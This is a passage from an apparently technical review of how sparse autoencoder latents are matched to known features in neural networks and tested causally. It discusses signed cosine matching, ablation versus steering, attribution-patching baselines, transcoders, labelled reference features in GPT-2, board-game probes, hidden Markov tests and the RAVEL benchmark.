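The ablation test was correct in all four rows. Latent 78 does not carry feature 8, so removing it should not affect feature 8. The error came from the earlier matching rule, which ignored the sign and paired the feature with a latent that fires only for the feature's opposite.

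Bal instead attributes the inert matches to superposition, and argues that no improvement in the SAE could remove them because the SAE learns one latent per line. This can't be the full explanation. A latent that stays off can't help to reconstruct feature 8, so if the SAE reconstructs that feature at all, it must use other latents. The simplest possibility is a second latent that points along feature 8 with a cosine of, say, 0.9995. Unsigned matching would still choose latent 78, because its absolute cosine is higher, at 0.9997.

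The audit contains some evidence for this. Features 2 and 4, the toy network's third antipodal pair, share a latent in the poor SAE but apparently produce no inert match in the good one. The good SAE probably has a separate latent for each, since one non-negative latent could hardly fire for two opposite directions. Repeating the match with signed cosines would show whether the other two pairs also have separate latents.

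SAEs trained on real models contain such opposite latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that in SAEs for both GPT-2 and Gemma, most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with a nearly opposite encoder and decoder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that for activations that vary along a single line, the best non-negative SAE uses one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite latents if it is dense. An unsigned rule scores the two partners almost equally, so it can easily pick the wrong one.

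Another remedy is to let latents take negative values, as *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes, so that one latent covers both ends of an axis such as male and female. This suits two ends of one concept better than it suits features 1 and 8, which are separate features that merely share a line. If one signed latent covered both, we could no longer tell from the latent which feature an ablation removes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by 30 to 40% in synthetic tests but increased it on both real models.

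### Reading and writing

A latent reads the activation through its encoder and writes to it through its decoder. Ablating a latent has an effect only if it does both. Steering replaces the latent's firing strength with a number the researcher chooses, so it tests only the decoder. Latent 78 writes to feature 8 without reading it, so steering it can change feature 8 even though ablating it does not.

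The high steering scores for such latents are weak evidence about the SAE. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, adds a vector along feature 8's direction, and any vector in that direction would work equally well, even one that didn't come from the SAE. A latent that plays no part in how the SAE represents the feature can therefore pass a sufficiency test that inserts it at a chosen strength. It would fail the version that keeps each latent at its natural strength $f_j(x)$, because that strength is zero.

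In language models too, a latent that fires on a concept may have little effect on whether the model writes about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the words that a latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score measures how well those words match the text on which the latent fires, and the output score how well they match what the model writes when the latent is turned up. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept.

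As a control, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* copies SAEs trained on image models and shuffles the encoders among the latents, which changes when each latent activates but not its decoder direction. Each of the 640 tested latents still had a decoder cosine of 1 with its partner in the copy, but ablating the partner never reproduced the change in the model's output caused by ablating the original latent.

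The paper also gives a formula that combines everything a match needs. Let $c$ be the signed cosine between two latents' directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their firing strengths across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The difference between what the two latents add to the layer, relative to the size of the first one's contribution, is

$$E=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

The paper predicts that an ablation will carry over if $E$ is at most 0.25. On matched latents from separately trained SAEs, this prediction was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in the main comparison. Researchers could use the same formula to match a latent to a planted feature. Latent 78 never fires for feature 8, so $r$ is 0 and $E$ is 1, the same as for a latent that adds nothing. A latent with the right direction and timing but only 60% of the strength would have an $E$ of 0.16 and pass.

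Latents that agree at the layer can still affect the output differently. One pair had an $E$ of 0.178, but comparing the resulting changes in the model's output gave an error of 0.451. The disagreement persisted on new images.

### The 77% figure

In the audit's abstract, Bal reports that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 cosine bar in the poor SAE are causally inert, meaning that the matched latent never fires when the feature is present. The results in the body of the paper do not support this. The 77% there is 17 inert matches out of all 22 well-represented features, whatever their cosine, and Bal names only one of the 17 as above the bar, at 0.92.

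The SAE's recovery rate also contradicts the abstract. Bal reports an average of 0.11 over three seeds, or two to three of the 22 features. A cosine threshold would therefore probably have rejected most of the 17 inert matches before any causal test.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with code that gives identical results on every run in a fixed computing environment.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
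| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The medians also include some recovered features from outside the 22.

The difference between 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 could easily be chance. Bal treats the new run as confirming the qualitative finding, and it does confirm that a latent can match a feature almost perfectly and never fire for it. But Bal attributes most of the original 17 cases to latents that kept losing the TopK competition to other latents, whereas all five inert matches in the new run come from antipodal pairs. The only remaining case of lost competition, a match with a cosine of 0.924, appeared when the code ran on Windows and disappeared on Linux. The poor SAE also recovered about a tenth of the features in the original run and four fifths in the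 new one, so the two runs tested very different SAEs.

Bal also finds that, among latents that do fire, those with a higher cosine tend to have a higher ablation specificity. Cosine correlates with log specificity at 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Bal concludes that cosine is least reliable on a bad dictionary, where researchers most need it. That may be right, but the evidence is only about 20 matches in each of two SAEs.

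One author ran the audit on one toy network, with one seed per SAE in the final run. More seeds would be practical, since the whole pipeline takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor and a hundred runs would take about five hours. By design, every feature affects its own output, so the audit can count the causal features a test misses, but it can't count false alarms because no feature lacks an effect. Each ablation also uses inputs with only one active feature, so the audit doesn't test the interactions between features that make ordinary activations difficult to analyze.

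Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, where the true features aren't known exactly. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight not about it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 60%. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the effects were not clearly more selective than general damage.

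One latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could be a fault in the dictionary, or the concept directions may share something unrelated to the concepts. Bal saw more of these shared matches after adding prompts written from a common template, which supports the second explanation.

### A recall of zero

A synthetic test by Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, includes the idle features that Bal's audit lacks. They planted 500 features in 64 dimensions, made 50 of them causal, and trained 24 ordinary SAEs, using eight dictionary sizes and three seeds. To find causal latents, they use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from a gradient instead of running it:

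$$\mathrm{AtP}_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,f_i(x)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output distribution moves. A latent counts as causal if its score exceeds a threshold. Sarkar and Deka checked recovery of the 50 causal directions at cosine thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and reported a recall of exactly zero in all 24 runs. They conclude that the score identifies latents whose firing affects the output, but that it does not recover the causal directions.

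A recall of zero is too low to support that conclusion, because random vectors should do better. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a cosine $Z$ with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so in 64 dimensions a typical value is about 0.125 in either direction. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search systems that needed the same baseline, gives the exact probability of a larger value in terms of the regularised incomplete beta function $I$:

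$$\Pr(|Z|>t)=I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{m-1}{2},\tfrac12\right)$$

For $m=64$ and $t=0.3$ this is about 1.5%, or 0.76% if only positive cosines count. That is small for one pair, but in a dictionary of 500 random latents, about 98% of the causal directions would have at least one positive match above 0.3. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the most extreme angles behave as the number of random vectors grows, which gives the baseline for a nearest-latent rule.

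If only one latent per run had passed the causal threshold, and it pointed in a random direction, there should still be about nine matches above 0.3 across the 24 runs, each with 50 randomly planted directions. The chance of getting none would be roughly 1 in 10,000.

This makes most of the obvious explanations unlikely. If the SAEs had learned nothing or only the idle features, or if attribution patching had selected the wrong latents, the latents would still overlap with some causal directions by chance. A strict matching rule could explain the zeros at the higher thresholds, since a random pair has a cosine above 0.5 only about once in 90,000 tries, but not the zero at 0.3.

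The most plausible remaining explanations are that no latent passed the causal threshold, leaving nothing to match, or that the comparison contained an error. Sarkar and Deka could check by counting the selected latents, measuring recall for the whole dictionary before selection, and running the same comparison with random vectors. Until then, the zero is not good evidence against the SAEs, the matching rule or the causal score.

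We would learn little about ablation tests of necessity even from a successful result. On Gemma-2-2B, the attribution scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with exact activation patching, but only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation. The correlation with mean ablation is not clearly different from zero.

### Random encoders and decoders

Sarkar and Deka also replaced parts of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B and counted how many of its 16,384 latents still passed the causal threshold. They had set the threshold so that 2% of the original latents would pass.

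| Version of the SAE | Latents that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 328 | 2.0% |
| Random decoder directions | 225 | 1.4% |
| Trained decoder directions, shuffled among latents | 170 | 1.0% |
| Random encoder, trained decoder | 3,040 | 18.6% |

A random encoder raises the count about ninefold. Sarkar and Deka infer that the trained encoder mainly keeps irrelevant latents off, and point out that nearly all latents (16,367) fire at some point with the random encoder. But 15,973 do with the trained one, so this small difference can't explain a ninefold increase. The number of latents that fire on each token, and how strongly they fire, probably matters more. A random projection followed by ReLU turns on about half the latents for any given token, and the attribution score multiplies each gradient by the firing strength. Testing a random encoder matched to the trained one in the number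 and strength of active latents per token would show how much of the increase remains.

The random decoder is just as important for calibration. About two thirds as many latents pass when their directions are random. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a latent corresponds to a feature the model uses, though the score may be right about the latents that pass. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in a causal editing test, where SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

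A test that requires a particular effect is harder for random directions to pass. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. It compared the effect of ablating each latent in a fully trained SAE with the effect of ablating its closest match in these random-decoder SAEs. None of the 3,200 matches in any of its three main settings reproduced the original change in the output, whereas 12 to 70% of matches between fully trained SAEs did.

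## Language models with reference features

The planted features described so far came from random generators or toy networks that never processed text. Researchers can also get reference features in small language models trained on ordinary sentences, either by designing the model so that its units are easy to see or by computing directions from labels on the prompts. In models trained on board games, the board position can serve as the reference. In all these cases, part of the reference is exact and the rest depends on an assumption about how the model works.

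### Neurons that are sparse by design

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model whose MLPs already have the structure that an SAE tries to find. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 that respond most strongly to a token write anything to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big)$$

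Row $i$ of $V_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the key of neuron $i$, the input pattern that makes it fire, and column $i$ of $V_{\mathrm{out}}$ is its value, the vector it adds when it fires. The model has 5 layers and 256 dimensions and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. An ordinary version of the model needs only 1,024 neurons per layer to predict the stories equally well.

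For any token, a researcher can see which neurons fire, how strongly, and what each one writes. The design doesn't guarantee that a neuron stands for a single concept, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether 100 random neurons do. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages on which it fired most strongly and had the model write a description. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to predict which of 20 new examples would make the neuron fire.

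| Model | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 |
| Ordinary, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, 1,024 neurons (equally good at prediction) | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, 8,192 neurons | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 of 8,192 active | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since widening an ordinary model to 8,192 neurons helped much less. The score measures whether a description predicts when a neuron fires, but it doesn't measure how the neuron affects the output.

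Korznikov and colleagues ran both causal tests on sets of neurons, using zero ablation, to find out which neurons a prediction depends on. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved about 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 left 20% of it. They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, allowing up to 50 neurons. Of the 16 prompts, 15 had a circuit that preserved 95% of the probability, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons. These sizes count only MLP neurons, because the attention heads stayed in place.

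The same circuits look very different under the two tests.

| Predicted word | Smallest circuit that keeps 95% of the probability | Share left after removing that circuit |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 neurons | 91% |
| read | 10 | 60% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| table | 19 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |

For "mirror", three neurons are nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways. This is the "or" problem in a model trained on text. For "table", removing 4 neurons cut the probability by at least 80%, but preserving it required 19, as we would expect if many of them had to act together.

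As a control, they removed 11 random neurons and found almost no change. If they drew these neurons from the whole model, the control has the same weakness described earlier for random latents. At most 40 of the 40,960 neurons fire on each token, so on a ten-token prompt about nine in ten random sets of 11 would contain no active neuron.

We know this model's units but not their causal roles. The circuits were found with the same kind of ablation that needs checking, so they can't be used to check it. Korznikov and colleagues also set a hunger neuron to −5 times its activation, which made "eat" much less likely. ReLU never lets that neuron go negative, so this is a form of steering and tests only the effect of the neuron's output.

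The model could still help calibrate tests on latents. A researcher can remove a neuron exactly, then remove the latent matched to it, and compare the two changes in the output. A large difference would suggest a fault in the autoencoder or the matching rule, because the causal test was the same both times. Korznikov and colleagues compared only directions and reconstructions, and did not intervene on latents.

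### Transcoders and SAEs on the same layer

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE. An SAE trained on an MLP's output $y$ receives $y$ and rebuilds it. A transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts $y$. Leaving out constant offsets,

$$\hat y_{\mathrm{SAE}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,y),\qquad \hat y_{\mathrm{TC}}=W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x)$$

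A transcoder's latents therefore have to imitate what the layer computes, while an SAE's latents only have to describe the result.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the third layer of their model, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active per token. The transcoder had an error of about 1% and the SAE 3.8%. The mean maximum cosine similarity between the learned output directions and the true value vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24.

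The obvious objection is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it is meant to recover. Korznikov and colleagues tested this objection by varying how many latents fire and how training selects them, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly.

| Variant | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 active latents | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active latents | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |
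| Matryoshka | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better every time, so its lead doesn't depend on an exact match. They also point out that the layer suits the SAE, because every output is a sum of at most 8 vectors from a dictionary of the right size.

These replies answer only part of the objection. Every variant of the transcoder still reads the layer's true input through one linear map, keeps the strongest of 8,192 units and writes through a second linear map, as the layer itself does. With the right weights, the main version could reproduce the layer perfectly. Even with the right decoder, an SAE would need an encoder that can identify from $y$ which neurons fired, and a single linear map followed by TopK may not be able to do this when 8,192 directions overlap in 256 dimensions. In this respect the transcoder's task is easier than the SAE's, although Korznikov and colleagues call it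 harder.

An ordinary dense MLP has no wide sparse layer for a transcoder to copy, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller there. Testing dictionary sizes other than 8,192, or a layer with a different internal structure, would help show how much smaller. The comparison is stronger evidence that SAEs can miss sparse linear features than that transcoders find them in general.

Even the transcoder's latents would be poor substitutes for neurons in a causal test. An average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. By the formula in the previous section, a latent at that angle would leave a relative error of at least 0.50 even if it fired at exactly the right times. That is twice the limit for predicting that an ablation will carry over. Some latents may match far better than average, but we can't tell how many from the average alone.

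The sparse model also offers a more realistic testbed. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which it did with an error of 7.8%. Most of the activity linked to one sparse neuron was spread across about 20 dense ones, and a typical dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Researchers could use the original sparse neurons as reference features for this dense layer, although the reference would be only approximate because the imitation is imperfect.

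### Directions computed from labels

Most models don't have such convenient neurons. Makelov and colleagues instead computed reference features for GPT-2 small from what they knew about each prompt in the Mary-and-John task. A prompt has three attributes: the name that should come next (IO, for indirect object), the repeated name (S, for subject), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They assume that the output of an attention head is roughly its average plus one vector for each attribute:

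$$a(p)\approx \mathbb{E}[a]+u_{\mathrm{IO}}+u_{\mathrm{S}}+u_{\mathrm{Pos}}$$

The vector for an attribute value is a conditional mean with the overall mean subtracted. For "Mary" as the answer, it is

$$u_{\mathrm{IO=Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a(p)\mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=\mathrm{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

If a head's output averages (2, 1) over all prompts and (5, 1) over those where Mary is the answer, the feature vector for Mary is the difference, (3, 0). This works because the three attributes vary independently in the prompts. If Mary usually came first when she was the answer, her vector would also contain part of the vector for order. For such cases, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

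The labels are exact, but it is an assumption that the model uses these attributes and adds them up in this way. Given enough data, an attribute that leaves no linear trace in the activations gets a vector of zero. But an attribute that leaves a trace without affecting the answer still gets a nonzero vector, so interventions are needed to show that the model uses these features.

### Testing and editing the reference features

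The first intervention applies the sufficiency and necessity tests described earlier to whole reconstructions $\hat a$, with the reconstruction error kept only in the necessity test. Makelov and colleagues measure behaviour by the logit difference $m$, the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and the repeated name, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model. In the notation used so far, writing $m(\bar a)$ for mean ablation and $m(\mathrm{rem})$ for the necessity intervention, the scores are

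$$\mathrm{Suf}=\frac{m(\hat a)}{m(M)},\qquad \mathrm{Nec}=1-\frac{|m(\mathrm{rem})-m(\bar a)|}{|m(M)-m(\bar a)|}$$

Suppose mean ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and removing the reconstruction lowers it to 0.9. The necessity score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8, because the error term still carries a fifth of the effect.

They applied these tests to groups of attention heads with a shared role. The reference features did well on both tests. SAEs trained on prompts from the task did somewhat worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did much worse. A low score for a general SAE therefore doesn't mean that the task lacks simple features, since the reference features did well with three vectors per activation.

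The editing test checks whether a feature controls one attribute and leaves the others alone. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, it computes

$$a_{\mathrm{edited}}=a-u_{\mathrm{IO=Mary}}+u_{\mathrm{IO=Mike}}$$

A researcher can also get the right result by running the model on the same sentence with Mike in it and copying the real activation across. The score is the share of prompts on which the edit and the real activation lead to the same next word. Edits using the reference features scored above 80% in every group of heads. For the repeated name, leaving the activation unedited often scored nearly as well, so those results are weak evidence of control.

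An SAE has no labelled latent for Mary, and several latents may share the job. Makelov and colleagues therefore let a search choose which latents to remove and which to add, up to a fixed number, so that the edited activation comes as close as possible to the real one. This avoids blaming an SAE for dividing the task differently, but it makes cheating possible. An SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could make any edit by swapping a single latent, without separating the attributes at all. So they also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit throws away. The share that belongs to latent $i$ is

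$$w_i=\frac{f_i v_i\cdot(\hat a-b)}{\lVert \hat a-b\rVert^2}$$

and an edit that removes a share close to 1 has replaced nearly everything.

The first results, from 2024, were poor. Standard SAEs trained on the task could change the order and, to a small extent, the answer, but this took more latents than reference features. General SAEs often needed 32 or more latents and sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than the standard task SAEs but about as well as the general SAEs. On this test, the directions learned by general SAEs were no more useful than random directions in an SAE trained on the task.

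Better task SAEs later closed most of the gap. In the 2025 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues tried TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They also chose more carefully which trained SAEs to use. Removing one latent and adding another was now enough to compete with the reference features, especially with TopK SAEs. Edits were less successful when the researchers chose latents by how well their firing matched the labels instead of by search.

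This shows that an SAE can learn features about as useful as the supervised ones, but the conditions were favourable. The SAEs were trained only on prompts from one task, and the TopK version used exactly 3 latents per activation, the number of attributes in the answer key. A researcher using a general SAE to study a new behaviour has neither advantage.

In a test closer to ordinary practice, Makelov and colleagues labelled each latent in their task SAEs with the attribute value, or combination of values, that best matched its firing, and accepted matches with an F1 of at least 0.6. Keeping only the matched latents often preserved much of the performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. The matched latents therefore matter as a group, but the result doesn't validate individual matches, because a few good matches could produce the effect even if many others were bad.

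Reference features also provided the evidence for occlusion, an SAE's tendency to learn only the larger of two properties. In one attention head, the answer and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but the SAEs learned latents for the answer and hardly any for the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the answer's slightly larger vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names the SAEs learned latents for.

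The answer key's main gap for calibration is that it has no negatives, meaning features that a test should reject, because all three attributes matter to the task. The location named in the sentence, such as "store", would be a good candidate, since it can probably be detected in the activations but shouldn't affect which name comes next. Computing the same vectors in InterpBench's Mary-and-John model, which was trained to implement a known circuit, would also make the answer key less dependent on a circuit inferred by ablation.

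### Choosing the components automatically

Makelov and colleagues knew where to intervene because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit by hand. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automate this mapping in *SAGE* so that researchers can compute reference features for other tasks and larger models.

The method starts with 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the name that should come next. For every connection between two attention heads, attribution patching estimates how much the logit difference would change if the signal came from the other prompt. The gradients are averaged over both prompts in a pair, which should give some credit to the inputs of "or" mechanisms as well as "and" mechanisms. The method keeps the highest-scoring connections, mean-ablates larger and larger subsets of them, and chooses the subset with the greatest effect. A least-squares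 fit to the outputs of the chosen heads then gives the reference features.

Testing SAEs at those heads would normally require a separate SAE for each head. Venhoff and colleagues instead use public SAEs for the residual stream, to which every head adds its output. Of the latents active on a token, they keep those whose directions align with the head's output at least as well as average, then refit the strengths of these latents to reconstruct that output.

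On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the reference features scored above 0.95 on necessity and sufficiency, and over 90% of their edits worked. Two public SAEs did worse on both tests, and even 16 changes often failed to edit the repeated name or the order. Venhoff and colleagues then used an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The reference features scored above 0.9 on both tests in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and over 80% of their edits worked. In the Gemma heads where edits mattered most, SAEs needed 16 changes to succeed 40 to 50% of the time. With 2 changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded on 25% of prompts, and one with about 16,000 succeeded on roughly 5%.

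The results for the reference features are good evidence that simple linear features exist at the chosen heads. The SAE scores are harder to interpret because refitting discards the strengths the SAE's encoder assigned and can even make them negative, so a score reflects the refitting as well as the SAE. A direct comparison with SAEs trained on the same heads would show how much this matters. Venhoff and colleagues note only that their results broadly agree with earlier results from Makelov and colleagues.

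Their sufficiency score can also be high when a reconstruction fails. It divides $|m(\hat a)-m(\bar a)|$ by $|m(M)-m(\bar a)|$, which discards the sign of the change. If the intact model has a logit difference of 3 and mean ablation gives 1, a reconstruction that lowers the difference to −1 gets a perfect score, although the wrong name now has the higher logit. This is unlikely to explain the reference features' success, since their edits work too, but it could raise a bad SAE's score.

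Choosing heads automatically also changes what an edit does. When Venhoff and colleagues edited the repeated name in one group of heads, the model stopped predicting either name and often chose a general word such as "the". They think the edit weakened the signal that suppresses the repeated name instead of replacing it with a signal for another name. A necessity test that counts only lost accuracy would not distinguish these two effects.

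### Board positions

Board games provide exact and far more detailed labels, because the rules determine what is on every square after any sequence of moves. Venhoff and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Karvonen and others that used chess and Othello to score SAEs in two ways. Coverage measures how many predefined board features the latents capture, and board reconstruction measures how well the latents reveal the full position. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Robert Huben in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in a model trained on Othello.

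Researchers know the exact state of the board but not how the model represents and uses it, and Makelov and colleagues raise this as a general concern about such evaluations. Suppose a model tracks whether the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move, while the reference feature is whether that piece is black. If both colours are equally common on that square at every turn, a latent that perfectly captures the model's own variable fires on half the black pieces and an equal number of white ones. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so a researcher would conclude that the SAE had missed the feature.

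Neither score requires an intervention. The rules determine which moves would become legal if a piece changed colour, so they could be used to make a causal prediction. A researcher could swap the latents for that piece's square and check whether the model's preferred moves change accordingly. If they didn't, the result would still be ambiguous, since the model might compute legal moves partly from the recent move history instead of from the board state.

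### A causal test with known hidden states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) does run causal tests against known states, although in a much simpler setting than a board game. The data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. Each state has its own probability distribution over the symbols, and X varied how much these distributions overlap. When they overlap little, the state is fairly easy to infer from the symbols. X trained 15 two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, sorted their activations into four clusters, and paired each cluster with a hidden state.

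The first test, state forcing, replaces an activation with the average activation of the cluster for a chosen state. The output should then match that state's symbol probabilities, which are known exactly. The second test replaces an activation with one from another sequence and checks whether the output changes more when the replacement comes from a different cluster. The table reports KL divergences between probability distributions. In the forcing columns, lower values mean a closer match to the chosen state.

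| How easily symbols reveal the state | No forcing | Right cluster | Wrong cluster | Extra change from a different-cluster donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 | 0.072 |
| Barely | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 | 0.002 |

In the first two settings, only the right cluster moves the output towards the chosen state. In the third, the right and wrong clusters work almost equally well, so the test gives no support for four separate internal states.

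The location of the intervention weakens the positive results. X replaced activations at `resid_post_1`, which under the usual numbering from zero is the output of the second and last layer. After that, the model only converts the activation into symbol probabilities, so swapping the whole activation gives the model the donor's prediction. The test would then show that activations in the same cluster lead to similar predictions, but it could not show how later layers use the state, because there are no later layers.

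The exact target is also too demanding. The experimenter knows the hidden state, but it can never be fully inferred from the symbols. Even an ideal observer would guess it correctly only 56% of the time in the easiest setting and 38% in the hardest. A well-trained model should therefore assign probabilities to all four states and predict a mixture, so a remaining gap of 0.323 isn't necessarily an error. Those probabilities can be calculated exactly and would be a better target than the state itself.

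X also trained an SAE with 128 latents, but only to test whether it helped recover how the process moves between states. The SAE made recovery slightly worse in the easiest setting and clearly worse in the other two. X did not remove or insert any SAE latents, so its causal tests apply to clusters of activations, not SAE features.

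## Swapping known attributes: RAVEL and the MIB benchmark

Labels can support a proper causal test in an ordinary language model if the model has learned several separate facts about the same thing. For example, it might complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". If some latents carry a city's country and nothing else, copying their values from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris should change the first completion to "Japan" and leave the second as "French". *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark built from swaps like this one.

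RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
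| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Some prompts query one attribute, either with a sentence or with a snippet of structured data that ends just before the value. Others are Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity without querying an attribute, such as "Tokyo is a large city". These have no right answer to check, so they serve only as sources for a swap.

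The data come in two splits. The entity split puts half the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, so the test uses cities that weren't in the training set. The context split uses the same entities in all three sets and divides the prompt templates in the same proportions. Huang and colleagues also filter the data for each model, because a swap can't locate a fact that the model hasn't learned. For Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, they kept 2,800 entities, and the model answered 94 to 97% of the remaining prompts correctly.

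### Cause and isolation

Each swap is an interchange intervention, with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source. The researcher intervenes on the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the city's name, where the model has processed the whole name and has probably retrieved much of its stored information about the city. The researcher overwrites the chosen latents with their Tokyo values, converts the full set of latents back into an activation, and runs the later layers on it.

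Let $A$ be the attribute that the feature $F$ should carry, $E$ the base entity and $E'$ the source entity. Write $x_A$ for a prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of $E$, and $\hat y_F(x_A,x')$ for the model's answer after we copy $F$ from the source prompt $x'$. The cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source's value:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\Pr\big[\hat y_F(x_A,x')=A_{E'}\big]$$

The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes alone, averaged over the set $\mathcal A$ of attributes without $A$ itself:

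$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Pr\big[\hat y_F(x_B,x')=B_E\big]$$

The combined score, which Huang and colleagues call Disentangle, is the plain average of the two scores. In the example below, we consider three attributes and try to move only the country from Tokyo to Paris.

| What we copy | Country of Paris | Continent | Language | Cause | Isolation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
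| Nothing | France | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole vector | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A perfect country feature | Japan | Europe | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the whole vector changes the country every time but also changes everything else. This gives the same combined score as doing nothing, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence of a separate country feature.

Like other tests that insert a feature, Cause tests sufficiency, but it leaves the rest of the vector in place, so a spare copy of "France" in latents we didn't swap could keep the answer from changing. Isolation tests selectivity, which we can't do with compiled models that perform only one task. A swap that only damages the model fails both tests.

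### Choosing which latents to swap

The matching rule here is the procedure that picks the latents. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the latents whose weights exceeded a cutoff. This finds latents that carry information about the attribute, whether or not later layers use that information.

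A learned binary mask chooses by effect instead. It gives each latent $i$ a trainable number $m_i$ and mixes the base value with the source value:

$$f_i=\big(1-\sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,f_i(b)+\sigma(m_i/T)\,f_i(s)$$

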